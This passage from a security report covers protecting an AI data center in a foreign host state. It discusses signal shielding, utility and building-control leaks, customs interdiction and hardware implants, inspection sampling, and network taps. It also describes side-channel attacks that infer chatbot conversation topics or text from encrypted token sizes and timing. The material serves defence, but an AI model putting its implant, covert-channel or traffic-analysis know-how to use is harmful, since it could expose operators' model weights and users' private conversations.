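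The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has a similar layout, with every machine that has network access to protected information inside a "Red Zone". The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and air ducts, power lines and fire-suppression pipes must pass through it without leaving a gap. The draft bans wireless equipment, and it bans windows unless safety codes require them. It also adds shielded racks for the machines that handle the weights, which is helpful abroad because a company can control a rack much more easily than a building.

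In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues don't require every ICD 705 rule at every site. Which rules apply depends on whether the operator fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. A site that only serves customers could probably spend less on soundproofing. The researchers also expect that AI data centers may need additional rules. Cooling is one obvious difficulty, because the American specifications generally require bars or grilles on any duct opening larger than 96 square inches (about 25 centimeters on each side), and an AI hall needs far larger flows of air or liquid than an office does.

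### Leaking signals and how shielding stops them

Changing currents in a computer produce weak radio waves, and they also send small ripples back along the power cable. If those signals vary with the data, someone who records them may be able to work out part of it. The U.S. government uses the name TEMPEST for its protections against this. Society of American Military Engineers' *Concept to Clearance* (2026) lists the main ones, and each blocks a different path:

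- **Radio shielding** surrounds the equipment with metal. Air passes through waveguides, narrow metal channels that block radio waves below a certain frequency.
- **Power filters** let the supply current in and hold back the faster ripples.
- **Non-conductive breaks** are sections of plastic or similar material in a metal pipe, which stop the pipe from carrying signals out of the room.
- **Grounding** gives stray currents a safe path to earth.
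- **Red/black separation** keeps cables with unencrypted data away from cables that leave the building, so that signals don't jump from one to the other.

The threat depends heavily on distance. The $3,000 key-extraction experiment that RAND cites shows that a closed door isn't enough protection. It is much weaker evidence for an attack from a substation several hundred meters away, where the signals of thousands of servers have mixed together. One 10-kilowatt server accounts for a ten-thousandth of a 100-megawatt load, and the changes caused by a single key are far smaller than that. An attacker would want a sensor on one server's power cable or just behind its rack, so the builders are a greater concern here than the power company.

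The operator has to order shielding before construction starts. The United States tightened its requirements in 2025, and Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, report that radio shielding must now be part of the walls, ceilings and doors. They expect many existing rooms to need a complete rebuild and warn that a retrofit may cost more than starting again. Security Industry Association (2026) says that U.S. sites have until the end of 2028 to comply. An AI operator that decided late would have to shut down halls full of expensive chips and let builders back in among them.

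Shielding also weakens when a door seal wears out or someone drills a hole for a new cable. The operator should measure the shielding when the room is finished and again after any work on the walls.

### What the power and water companies can learn

The power company can learn about the site as a whole without a hidden sensor. The application for a grid connection shows how large the operator intends the site to be, often years before it opens. Once the site is open, the meter records how much power it uses.

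The pattern of a data center's power use can reveal what kind of work it is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. It may also drop when the run saves a copy of the weights or when a fault stops it. Power use for customer inference is more likely to follow the time of day and the working week. A power company with a fast enough meter could therefore probably tell training from inference, estimate the number of chips in use and see when a long training run ended. An intelligence service could use that timing to judge when a new model was ready to steal.

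At a site that only serves customers, the host can learn roughly how busy the service is from the electrical load, which is mostly a commercial loss. The load would not reveal the model weights or what any customer typed. The operator can hide some of the pattern with batteries, which absorb short swings, or by giving idle chips filler work, which wastes electricity. Neither method hides the site's average consumption over a month.

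The power meter becomes more dangerous if someone already controls software on the servers, because that software could signal to whoever reads the meter by raising and lowering the load. At one bit per second, sending a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes, while sending a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years. Batteries and power conditioning make the signal harder to read, but the main defense is to keep unapproved software off the servers and to store keys where such software can't reach them.

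Water use reveals the same information less precisely. Many cooling systems evaporate water to remove heat, so consumption rises with the computing load and also in hot weather. A closed cooling loop needs much less water, so the water company can infer less from the site's consumption.

If the operator generates power on site, the local power company has no meter there and no reason to send repair crews. But the operator then needs fuel. A gas supplier's meter would show the total load, though probably not how it changes from second to second. Diesel arrives by truck, and the host can recruit the drivers. Turbines also need technicians, but the operator can choose the firm that sends them. If the site keeps a grid connection as a backup, the power company still has equipment there and a reason to visit.

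### When the host cuts the supply

No design prevents the host from cutting off a site on its territory. The host can order the power company to disconnect the site, close a gas valve, stop fuel trucks at the gate or restrict water during a drought. It can also delay a connection. Hyde reported that when the Americans were considering an additional building in Moscow, Soviet officials said the local utility network could not support both that building and the unfinished one. The United States would have to pay for an upgrade and possibly wait for it.

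Cutting off power or water stops the service, but whether it also exposes anything depends on how the operator has prepared for the hours afterwards. Batteries and generators should keep the locks, cameras and intrusion alarms running longer than the servers, since the building is easier to enter when they are off. The servers should shut down in a way that removes working keys from memory.

When power returns after an outage, staff in the home country may receive key requests from thousands of machines at once, and they will be under pressure to approve them quickly. An intelligence service that had tampered with a few machines during the outage would benefit from the hurry. The operator should therefore check the logs, seals and camera recordings from the outage before it releases any keys, even though customers will wait longer.

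The layout of the site can remove the power company's excuse to come inside. If the utility's transformers, switches and meters stand in a separate fenced yard at the edge of the site, its crew can do every repair there. The same goes for water meters and gas valves. The operator's own electricians then handle everything between the yard and the server halls.

### Fire alarms and building controls

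The host has good reason to require a fire alarm that calls the fire brigade automatically. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICS 705-1*, ICD 705 secure rooms also have to meet fire codes. The operator can't refuse the alarm's outside connection, so it has to limit what passes through it.

Building controls, the computers that run the cooling, ventilation, lighting and power, are a bigger problem. Their suppliers often want remote access for maintenance. Temperature readings from each hall show where the machines are working hardest, and door sensors show when guards make their rounds. Someone who can change the settings can also switch off the cooling and create an emergency that brings outsiders in.

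Two years after the Le Monde report, suspected Chinese hackers used a group of servers in the basement of an annex to copy footage from security cameras across the African Union's campus, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2020). The organization's staff had not noticed. VOA reports that Japan's computer emergency team saw the unusual traffic and warned them in January 2020. China dismissed the report. An operator should assume that its cameras and controls are worth attacking even if they have no connection to its servers.

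The American specifications require a list of every outside connection to a secure room's building systems, with the purpose and protection of each. They ban electronic notification systems with parts outside the room unless security or safety rules require them or the responsible official approves them. If an emergency loudspeaker system extends outside the room, its wiring must enter at one point. Because a loudspeaker can also work as a microphone, a one-way system needs an amplifier that carries sound into the room. A two-way system must alert the people inside whenever it is switched on.

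A fire alarm can be simpler still, using a relay, a switch that is either open or closed, to signal to the fire brigade that there is a fire in a given building. The relay has no network address and can't carry commands back in. If the host wants live temperature or smoke readings, the operator can install a second set of sensors for it outside the closed rooms. If the host requires its own control box, that box should also stand outside those rooms, with no data connection to the operator's systems.

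Remote maintenance connections should stay disconnected until the operator's staff have approved a specific job and can watch it. Some suppliers will charge more for this or refuse to guarantee a quick repair. If the host insists on permanent remote control of the cooling, the operator should treat an unexplained cooling failure as a possible attempt to get someone into the data center.

### Verdicts

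These verdicts assume that the operator has its own crew build the closed, shielded rooms and then tests them. If local builders finish those rooms unobserved, the host's intelligence services can get to the keys, and no later sweep can reliably prevent it.

| Route | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the outer building | Closed for weights and keys; open for staff conversations | Shielding separates the servers from the shell, but people talk in offices |
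| Devices in the closed rooms | Detectable, with some doubt | A small crew and controlled materials make hiding something risky, but no search can prove a wall clean |
| Altered locks, door sensors and spare conduits | Detectable | The operator can replace the locks and sensors and compare every opening with the plans |
| Floor plans | Open | The host can get them from the permit file |
| Power and water meters | Open for the site's size and activity; closed for weights and keys while the servers run only approved software | The meters see only the total |
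| Leaking radio and power-line signals | Closed at a distance; open to a sensor beside an unshielded machine | Signals weaken and mix as they travel |
| Cutting power, water or fuel | Always possible; closed as a route to secrets if keys disappear at shutdown and checks come before restart | The host controls the supply, but an outage does not decrypt anything |
| Fire alarm link | Closed if it is a simple relay | It carries one signal, and only outward |
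| Building controls with remote access | Open if the link is permanent; detectable if staff connect and watch each session | The same link can carry readings out and commands in |

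## Shipping servers through customs and checking them on arrival

Closed, shielded rooms protect servers from anything hidden in the local walls, but not from something already inside a server when it arrives. Interdiction is diverting a shipment in transit to inspect or alter it. The host state has little need to do this, because every imported server already has to stop at its customs service.

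### From the factory to the rack

A manufacturer assembles an AI server from chips, boards and disks from several countries. The host state usually has no official powers at the factory, though its intelligence service might recruit a worker there. The service can learn of a shipment from the freight papers, which name the sender, receiver and contents. If the plane stops in a third country, that country's intelligence services also get an opportunity to access the servers.

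The host state's customs officers can generally hold a commercial import lawfully until its paperwork is in order and the duties are paid, and they can open the crates. A query about a tariff code may keep a pallet in a customs warehouse for weeks, and the operator can't tell whether the query is genuine or a pretext. Some countries also require approval for encryption or radio equipment, and the approving authority may ask for a sample unit. Before the first shipment, the operator's lawyers should find out how long customs can hold goods, whether the importer may watch an inspection and whether officers must record what they opened.

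A truck, often with a local driver, then takes the crates to the site, and the police can stop it on the way. The operator gets full control of the servers only when they reach its loading dock, which is the place to inspect them.

The operator can remove the most obvious prize by shipping servers empty, with no weights, keys or customer data on them. An officer who copies every disk then gets nothing of value, so this part of the route is closed. The remaining danger is that someone alters the server and waits for the operator to load the secrets. There are three broad ways to do that:

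| Alteration | What the attacker does | What it still needs before any data gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Added component | Hides a small device on a board, in a connector or in a power supply | Electrical power, a position where keys or data pass unencrypted, and a way out, such as a radio or the server's network link |
| Changed firmware | Replaces the built-in software that starts or manages the server | A way past the signature checks at startup, access to unencrypted data, and a network connection to the outside |
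| Swapped part | Exchanges a disk, network card or chip for a look-alike | Matching serial numbers and, for some chips, a secret identity key; then unencrypted data and a way out |

The last column covers what can still protect the operator if inspections miss an implant. The implant is useless if it can read only encrypted data or can't send anything. Shielding blocks its radio, and strict limits on outbound traffic stop it from sending the weights, but a short key could still get out. The implant could also store the key until someone removes the part for repair.

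### What intelligence services have done

The clearest account of interdiction is an internal NSA newsletter article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). In it, a manager describes how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, took them to a secret location, and installed beacons, which are implants that later contact the agency over the internet. Staff then repacked the devices and sent them on. The manager ranked these operations among the most productive his unit ran.

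In one case the equipment was going to Syria's state telephone company. The beacon called back only after several months, so a week of network monitoring on arrival would probably have found nothing. The NSA then discovered that a mobile phone network used the same equipment and began collecting records of who called whom and from where. The article advertises the unit's successes and gives no count of failures, so an operator can't use it to estimate how often interdiction works. Cisco denounced the practice when the article became public in May 2014 with photographs of staff opening a Cisco package (*Cisco slams NSA for intercepting packages en route to customers*, 2014).

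The Soviet Union similarly bugged typewriters used by U.S. diplomats, probably while the machines were in customs. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an NSA history of Project GUNMAN, recounts that the Americans learned in 1983 of a Soviet implant in an allied embassy. The NSA then replaced the electronic equipment in the U.S. embassy in Moscow and took the old machines home. In July 1984 a technician found a bug inside an IBM Selectric typewriter. The search eventually found 16 altered typewriters, 13 in the embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate. The oldest had gone to Moscow in 1976.

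The bug sat inside a metal bar that looked solid. Its sensors registered the movement of the parts that position the type ball, and its electronics turned each movement into a four-bit code. The bug stored up to eight characters, then sent them by radio to a listening post. The embassy's cipher machines gave no protection because the bug captured the text before anyone encrypted it. A well-placed implant in a server would likewise capture data before it was encrypted.

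NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install the bug in half an hour. Maneki concludes that Soviet intelligence most likely installed it while customs officials had the typewriters, and reports no sign that any American had helped. This is an inference, because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not work out when the machines had arrived, where they had been placed or who had used them.

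American authorities have reportedly added hardware to AI servers too. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters story in The Nation Thailand, reports that the authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments they suspected were heading illegally to China. In one 2024 case, Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. The sources were anonymous and did not know who had installed the trackers or where along the route. Dell said it knew of no such government program. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) notes that U.S. law enforcement has used such trackers for decades.

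If the story is accurate, someone opened AI servers in transit, added location trackers and sent them on. This is not evidence of spying on AI models, because a location tracker doesn't need to read anything the server computes. One source had seen pictures of resellers removing trackers, which suggests that a careful look inside catches crude additions.

The most famous story about altered servers is doubtful. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had placed tiny chips on motherboards from the American manufacturer Supermicro and gained access to about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all issued detailed denials, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt those denials. Dark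 Reading's *Bloomberg Hardware Hacking Story Faces Fierce Backlash From Apple & DHS* reports that Bloomberg stood by its story and cited 17 interviews with government and company insiders.

Supermicro then hired the investigation firm Nardello & Co., which tested current motherboards and versions sold to Apple and Amazon. MacRumors (2018) reported that the firm found no unauthorized parts or outgoing signals. Bloomberg published a sequel in February 2021, which Supermicro (2021) also rejected. The company quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the incident had occurred, and said that no customer or government agency had ever told it of finding such a chip. Supermicro has an obvious interest in the matter, and tests of samples can't clear every board. But the NSA article and the typewriters are better evidence for an operator to plan from.

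### Couriers, secret routes and seals

When the NSA sent replacement equipment to Moscow in 1984, it wrapped the crates in burlap to mark them as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs could not inspect. Two couriers with security clearance flew with the equipment to Frankfurt, where Americans guarded it in a warehouse until the embassy had room. A company can't claim diplomatic status for its own imports. It also has far more to move, since 10,000 AI servers at 100 kilograms each would weigh 1,000 tons, compared with about 10 tons of equipment in the Moscow operation.

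An operator can send couriers with the most sensitive machines, such as those that handle cryptographic keys. Couriers will notice if someone takes a crate away or holds it longer than planned, but they can't see alterations made at the factory or in a customs shed they aren't allowed to enter.

Keeping the route secret helps mainly against people who need time to prepare. The operator can book flights late and choose at the last moment which servers go to which country. If a manufacturer builds 50,000 identical servers and the operator picks 10,000 at random for the host country, a server implanted at the factory has a one in five chance of ending up there. The secrecy ends at the border, where the customs declaration names the recipient.

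Tamper-evident packing is meant to show whether someone opened a crate, but ordinary seals are not enough for this. According to Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers*, the journalist Glenn Greenwald wrote that the NSA repackaged altered devices with a factory seal. For its own shipment to Moscow, the NSA used plastic bags that it believed nobody in the Soviet Union could reproduce, and staples with microscopic markings. Light sensors in the trailers recorded the date whenever anyone opened the doors. Staff also coated components inside the machines with a material that would reveal tampering. As far as the NSA knows, the Soviets did not interfere with the shipment.

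An AI operator can copy most of this, and it should send photographs of the seals separately from the goods. But a customs officer may lawfully break a seal, and the broken seal proves only that customs opened the crate. The operator's staff should ask to attend, film the inspection and reseal the crate at once. If customs opens a crate without them, the operator should either inspect every server in it, send the servers back, or use them only for work that involves nothing worth stealing. Seals also can't reveal an implant installed before the server was packed.

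### Checking the firmware

The operator can also use attestation to check new servers. In a measured boot, each piece of startup software takes a fingerprint of the next piece before running it, so changed firmware shows up in the signed statement. The check is quick enough to run on every server rather than only a sample.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines how attestation works on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Nvidia signs the firmware, and a small security processor on the chip checks the signatures before starting the main control software. If a customs technician loaded unsigned firmware or installed a counterfeit chip without a valid identity key, the chip should therefore fail the check.

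The operator can strengthen this check by getting the list of chip identities directly from the manufacturer. Otherwise, someone could replace a whole board with an altered one that carries genuine chips from another source, and every signature would still be valid. With the list, the operator would see that the chips are not the ones it bought.

Attestation doesn't reveal a probe beside the chip, and power supplies, fans and cables may contain small controllers that nobody measures. Nvidia's design also doesn't try to stop attackers who open the chip's package to probe its connections. Gu and colleagues describe much of the system as closed and poorly documented, so an operator must trust the manufacturer on many details. An attacker who obtains signing keys can forge attestations, which should be dealt with as part of defending the running chip.

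The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adds a test before acceptance. The operator tries to bypass the protections on a sample of AI chips, for example by loading unsigned firmware or reading a chip's protected memory from the host server. This can show that a protection is missing or switched off, but it won't find a dormant implant that leaves the protections working.

### Weighing, X-rays and taking servers apart

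Weighing every server is practical, but it finds only large changes. A one-gram component adds a thousandth of a percent to a 100-kilogram server, and ordinary differences in screws and cables may weigh more. Weighing a single circuit board or power supply works better because there is less other material to hide the difference.

X-rays can show an extra part inside something that looks solid, as they did with the typewriters. But the Americans had X-rayed typewriters in Moscow in 1978 and found nothing. The technician had assumed that a bug would draw power from the machine, so he imaged only the motor and the parts that started it. The implants of that time ran on batteries. An AI operator should remove thick metal heat sinks, which block the view, and then image whole boards, including the parts it considers harmless.

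The inspectors also need to know what a normal machine looks like. Before the 1984 shipment, the NSA took every replacement item apart, X-rayed it and recorded its oddities for later comparison. Inspectors compared X-rays of the old equipment with known standards for each item, but differences were not always easy to interpret. When the technician found extra circuits in the typewriter, his colleagues argued over whether they were a bug, since some models contained memory circuits. He later said he had been lucky to find them, because after so many hours of looking at X-rays he could easily have missed them. *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (2025), a study of the exploding pagers and walkie-talkies in Lebanon, suggests using machine learning to search scans for anomalies that people overlook.

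Taking a server apart lets inspectors examine both sides of each board, but not the inside of the chips. In 2023, Puschner and colleagues tested a way to check the chips themselves. They photographed the silicon of four chips with an electron microscope and compared the pictures with the design files to find places where someone had replaced one logic cell (a small standard building block) with another. The chips came from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer manufacturing generations. The method missed some replacements, all on the 28-nanometer chip, which also produced most of the false alarms.

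It was unclear whether blurry pictures or the chip designs had caused the misses. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalyzed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). They averaged many pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of its vertical connections with those of other cells of the same width. On the original test, their method found every replacement on all four chips. It gave fewer false alarms than before on three of them, but more on the 65-nanometer chip, where bright spots in the images looked like connections.

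The test that produced that perfect score left out the replacements that are hardest to detect. On every chip they studied, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same or nearly the same in these pictures. In most pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs, so swapping one for the other reverses a signal. The researchers used such pairs to design a backdoor for a small open-source processor. The backdoor gives an attacker unauthorized privileges, and this kind of inspection would not detect it. Chip designers can avoid the look-alike cells with little overhead, but a data center operator can't replace them after buying the chip.

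Dorschel and colleagues assume that the attacker changes the design before the factory makes the chip. A customs technician can't rewire a finished AI chip this way, so he would need a replacement made in advance. Few states could manufacture a convincing copy of a leading AI chip, whose features are much smaller than those in the test. The older, simpler controllers elsewhere in a server are easier to imitate. Microscope inspection destroys the chip and requires the manufacturer's design files, so it suits a few suspicious parts better than routine checks.

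Electrical measurements may fill part of the gap between a quick functional test and a laboratory examination. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, recorded the power use of a small controller while it ran a standard task. They trained a machine-learning model only on recordings from unaltered operation, so that it would flag anything unusual without having seen an attack. This is a proof of concept on simple hardware, and a server with thousands of parts is far noisier. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes related work in which changes in a circuit's electrical resistance to varying signals revealed probes on a board or added resistors. These methods compare each part with a measurement of it untouched, so the operator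 should have the factory take that measurement before shipping.

### How many servers to inspect

Thummala and colleagues say that a thorough laboratory examination takes days to weeks per device. The operator therefore has to choose a sample. Suppose it receives 10,000 servers, an intelligence service has altered 10 of them, and inspectors examine 500 at random. Each altered server has a 95 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the inspectors examine none of the ten is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent.

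That calculation assumes they recognise every alteration they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching a given altered server falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the chance of catching at least one falls to about 22 percent. In general, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f* × *r*)ᵏ, where *f* is the fraction of servers inspected, *r* is the chance of recognising an alteration and *k* is the number of altered servers.

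| Altered servers out of 10,000 | Chance of a catch with 500 inspected: all recognised / half recognised | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance: all recognised / half recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% / 2.5% | 9,500 / impossible |
| 10 | 40% / 22% | about 2,600 / about 5,200 |
| 100 | 99% / 92% | about 300 / about 600 |

Random sampling is likely to catch an attacker who alters servers in bulk but miss one who alters only a handful. A host's intelligence service would probably alter a handful, since a single good implant may be enough to copy a key. Inspecting a large sample also takes a lot of time and money. If each inspection took one week, 50 inspection benches would need ten weeks for 500 servers and a year for 2,600. If each inspection destroyed a $300,000 server, inspecting 500 would cost $150 million. The operator can therefore fully tear down only a small share of the servers,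 with faster checks such as X-rays on a larger share.

An inspection method that raises the recognition rate from half to nearly all has the same effect as inspecting twice as many servers. A larger sample also can't fully make up for a low recognition rate. If one of 10,000 servers is altered and the recognition rate is half, inspecting every server still leaves a 50 percent chance of missing the altered one.

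The operator should concentrate its inspections on the machines that will handle keys or decrypt incoming traffic. If there are only 50 of these, its staff can examine them all in detail. They should choose the machines for these roles at random after the whole shipment has arrived, so that a customs technician can't know which crates will contain them. This approach helps less with the servers that run the model, because any of them may hold the weights. To protect those servers, the operator depends more on chips that keep the weights encrypted outside the processor's package.

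Even a modest chance of being caught may deter the host. In the earlier example, where exposure would harm the host fifty times as much as the access would benefit it, spying stopped being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed 2 percent. If the host has altered ten servers, inspecting 500 gives a much higher chance than that, even if the inspectors recognise only half of the alterations. If it has altered only one, the chance falls to 2.5 percent, barely above the threshold. But finding an implant doesn't prove who put it there, and the host can blame the factory or another country. X-rays from the factory and a full record of the seals would narrow down when the alteration happened. If the server was clean when it left the factory and its seals were intact until customs opened the crate, the host would have more trouble denying responsibility.

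These measures make bulk alteration and most crude tampering detectable. The host state could still steal secrets through a few expertly altered servers unless other defences keep the implants away from unencrypted secrets. One such defence is the shielded racks in the SL5 draft, which must weaken radio signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. That range includes the 30, 60 and 90 megahertz frequencies at which the Moscow typewriters transmitted.

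### Repairs, spare parts and discarded disks

The altered typewriters arrived in several batches between 1976 and 1984, and the NSA identified five generations of the Soviet bug. A data center's host state has similar opportunities to tamper with deliveries for as long as the center runs, because replacement parts keep arriving. If 5 percent of 10,000 servers need a new part each year, about ten parts arrive every week.

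A replacement part is a better target than a server in the first shipment. It is often shipped alone and in a hurry, and staff may plug it into a machine that already holds secrets. Thummala and colleagues warn that the origin of replacement parts can be harder to establish than that of new equipment, and that legitimate reprogramming during repairs can conceal unauthorized changes. If the host can cause failures, for example by disturbing the power supply, it can influence when the operator orders parts.

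The operator should therefore buy several years' worth of common spares with the original servers, inspect them in the same way and keep them in a guarded room. Staff can then pick a part at random without waiting for an urgent shipment to clear customs. In 1984, the NSA struggled to buy replacements quickly. The embassy needed 250 typewriters that could run on Soviet electricity, and the agency could find only 50.

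The operator's own technicians should make the repairs, or at least watch anyone the manufacturer sends. A repaired server should pass the same firmware checks as a new one before it gets its keys back. The operator needs a record of every serial number, repair and location for the life of the site, so that investigators who find one implant can trace the other parts from the same delivery. The SL5 draft calls for repeated physical inspections after a component enters service. The operator could also send a few randomly chosen servers back to its home country each year for a full examination.

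Faulty parts can carry information out of the building. A manufacturer may want a broken disk back under warranty, which would send it through local couriers and customs again. Encryption protects the disk's contents if the operator has used it from the first day and the host never gets the key. Overwriting a solid-state disk can leave old data in areas that ordinary commands don't reach. The operator should negotiate the right to keep failed disks, then destroy their encryption keys and shred the disks on site before a local waste company takes the fragments.

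Other parts need the same care, because network cards and the small computers that manage servers may store passwords or settings, and any part could contain an implant that would carry collected data out with it. An AI chip loses the contents of its working memory without power but keeps the identity key burned into it. If someone took a discarded chip from the waste and the operator had forgotten to remove it from the approved list, they could still use it to request a working key from the server at home.

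## Sending data over the host state's cables

Even if the servers pass every inspection, their outputs leave the site over equipment that the host state owns, licenses or can enter. The state's intelligence service can copy traffic there more easily than it can alter a server in customs, because it never has to touch the operator's machines.

### From the fence to the undersea cable

Traffic from the server halls leaves the site through a few routers at its edge. It often then travels over dark fiber, a strand of glass that the operator rents unlit and connects to its own lasers. The strand leads to a carrier's building or to an internet exchange point, where many networks connect their routers to exchange traffic. Answers for local users continue through the users' phone or internet companies. Traffic for other continents goes to a cable landing station, where an undersea cable comes ashore.

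On dark fiber, a technician can insert a splitter that diverts some of the light. The operator can watch for a drop in signal strength, but a splitter that takes 1 percent of the light lowers the signal by only about 0.04 decibels, less than a dirty connector can. Inside a carrier's building, an engineer can configure a router to copy all traffic to another port. Carriers use this function to find faults, and it doesn't weaken the original signal, so the operator has nothing to measure. Landing stations are the best places to eavesdrop because a country may have only a few and most of its overseas traffic passes through them.

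The host state may be able to copy data through the carriers without breaking in anywhere. A carrier needs a licence, which may oblige it to install interception equipment and keep its use secret. Germany's reform would let its foreign intelligence service store copied content for months. Hackers such as Salt Typhoon may also take over the access that carriers build. An operator can't prevent this copying and usually can't detect it, so it should assume that someone copies the traffic on every link and concentrate on making the copies useless.

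### The taps between Google's and Yahoo's data centers

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that intelligence services had tapped links that Yahoo and Google believed were private. *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), the Tico Times' republication of the story, describes a program named MUSCULAR that the NSA ran with its British counterpart, GCHQ. The Post based its story on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and on interviews with officials. The White House and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would not confirm or deny it.

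Google and Yahoo had data centers on four continents. Google protected its data centers with round-the-clock guards, heat-sensitive cameras and biometric checks. Each company had reportedly bought or leased thousands of miles of fiber for its own use. Google encrypted traffic between users and the edge of its network, but its servers there removed the encryption, and data then moved between data centers unencrypted. A hand-drawn sketch on an NSA slide marked the edge of Google's network with a note that encryption is "added and removed here!"

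The two agencies copied entire data flows at undisclosed points along the cables. GCHQ put the copies into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. NSA tools then decoded the companies' internal data formats, and filters discarded what the analysts didn't want, such as pages that Google's web crawler had collected. The British operators let the NSA contribute 100,000 search terms. In the 30 days before 9 January 2013, the program sent 181,280,466 new records to NSA headquarters, about six million a day. The records showed who had emailed whom and included text, audio and video. Yahoo sometimes moved whole email archives between data centers, so one transfer could expose years of messages.

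The NSA could already get data from both companies lawfully through PRISM, a court-supervised program. The story suggests that it tapped the cables as well because collection on this scale would have been illegal inside the United States, but abroad the agency could presume that anyone using a foreign link was a foreigner. An AI operator therefore can't assume that a host with good legal powers will use only those powers, and the operator's own government may also face fewer legal limits on collecting traffic abroad.

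About a month before the story appeared, Google's security chief, Eric Grosse, announced that the company was racing to encrypt the links between its data centers. After publication, Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged" (Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013)). Yahoo had announced no such plans when the story appeared, but it promised in November 2013 to encrypt its links and reported in April 2014 that it had done so. An eavesdropper can still tap an encrypted link but can't read the data collected from it.

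An AI site can easily repeat the mistake. Its staff may encrypt customers' connections but let backups, logs or model weights move unencrypted between two halls because the company owns the cable.

### What each layer of encryption hides

Network engineers divide a connection into layers, from the physical line at the bottom to the application at the top. Encrypting one layer leaves the information in the layers below it readable.

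| Encryption | Runs between | Hides | Leaves visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| File encryption | Whoever encrypts the file and whoever has its key | The file's contents, in transit and on disk | The file's approximate size, and when and where it moved |
| TLS, the encryption used by secure websites | A customer's device and the operator's server | Questions and answers | Both internet addresses, often the server's name, and the size and timing of messages |
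| Tunnel at the network layer (layer 3) | Two gateways | Also the addresses of the machines behind the gateways | The gateways' addresses, packet sizes and timing |
| Link encryption (layer 2 or below) | The two ends of one line | Also the gateways' internet addresses | That the line exists and how busy it is, unless filler keeps the rate constant |

An inline network encryptor is a dedicated device that encrypts everything leaving a site on a given link. Manufacturers sell encryptors for several network layers; Thales' *Network Encryption Solutions*, for example, advertises devices for layers 2, 3 and 4. Encryptors work well between the operator's own sites. A large customer such as a bank could also lease a line to the data center and install an encryptor on it, with filler traffic to hide when its staff are using the model.

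Ordinary customers don't have an encryptor at home, so only TLS protects their conversations. With the usual TLS ciphers, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant, according to *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025). This reveals little on most websites, but a chatbot usually streams its answer in tokens as the model produces them. An eavesdropper may then see the length of each fragment and the pause before the next.

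### Guessing the topic from size and timing

Traffic analysis means learning from the size, timing and destination of encrypted messages without reading them. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used token lengths to reconstruct 27 percent of an AI assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53 percent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, then tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and inserted random spaces so that no provider could reuse a stored answer. They recorded only the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them. They trained three kinds of classifier on these recordings and tested them on 20 new phrasings.

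The main score is 100 percent if a classifier separates every money-laundering conversation from the others, and about 50 percent if it guesses. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent. The lowest score was 71 percent, for an Amazon model. Message sizes alone were enough in most cases.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations for 17 models without any false alarms. This projection is weak because the test's 11,716 ordinary questions were too few to measure such rare errors. A classifier that raised no false alarms on any of them could plausibly still raise one for every 4,000 ordinary questions. At that rate, an intelligence service that caught a fifth of the target conversations would get about 13 false alarms for every correct detection.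 It could reduce the false alarms by watching the same person for several weeks. McDonald and Bar Or likewise expect repeated conversations and larger training sets to make the attack stronger, although real networks are noisier than their test.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, tried to recover the conversations themselves. They assumed an eavesdropper who can also use the application as a customer, which any intelligence service could arrange. The attacker collects sample conversations with their encrypted traffic, finds those whose traffic is most similar to the victim's, and has a language model write text that fits the observed lengths. The attacker then submits these guesses to the application and keeps the ones whose traffic best matches the victim's. On medical and legal applications, the method recovered an average of about 70 percent of the information in each conversation.

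The questions followed fixed templates, which makes that result less alarming. Many of the medical questions asked which disease from a given list matched a patient's symptoms, so the attacker had much less to guess than in a free conversation. But the attack needed little data or computing power. The researchers collected at most about 10,000 traffic recordings per service, and training a topic classifier took ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

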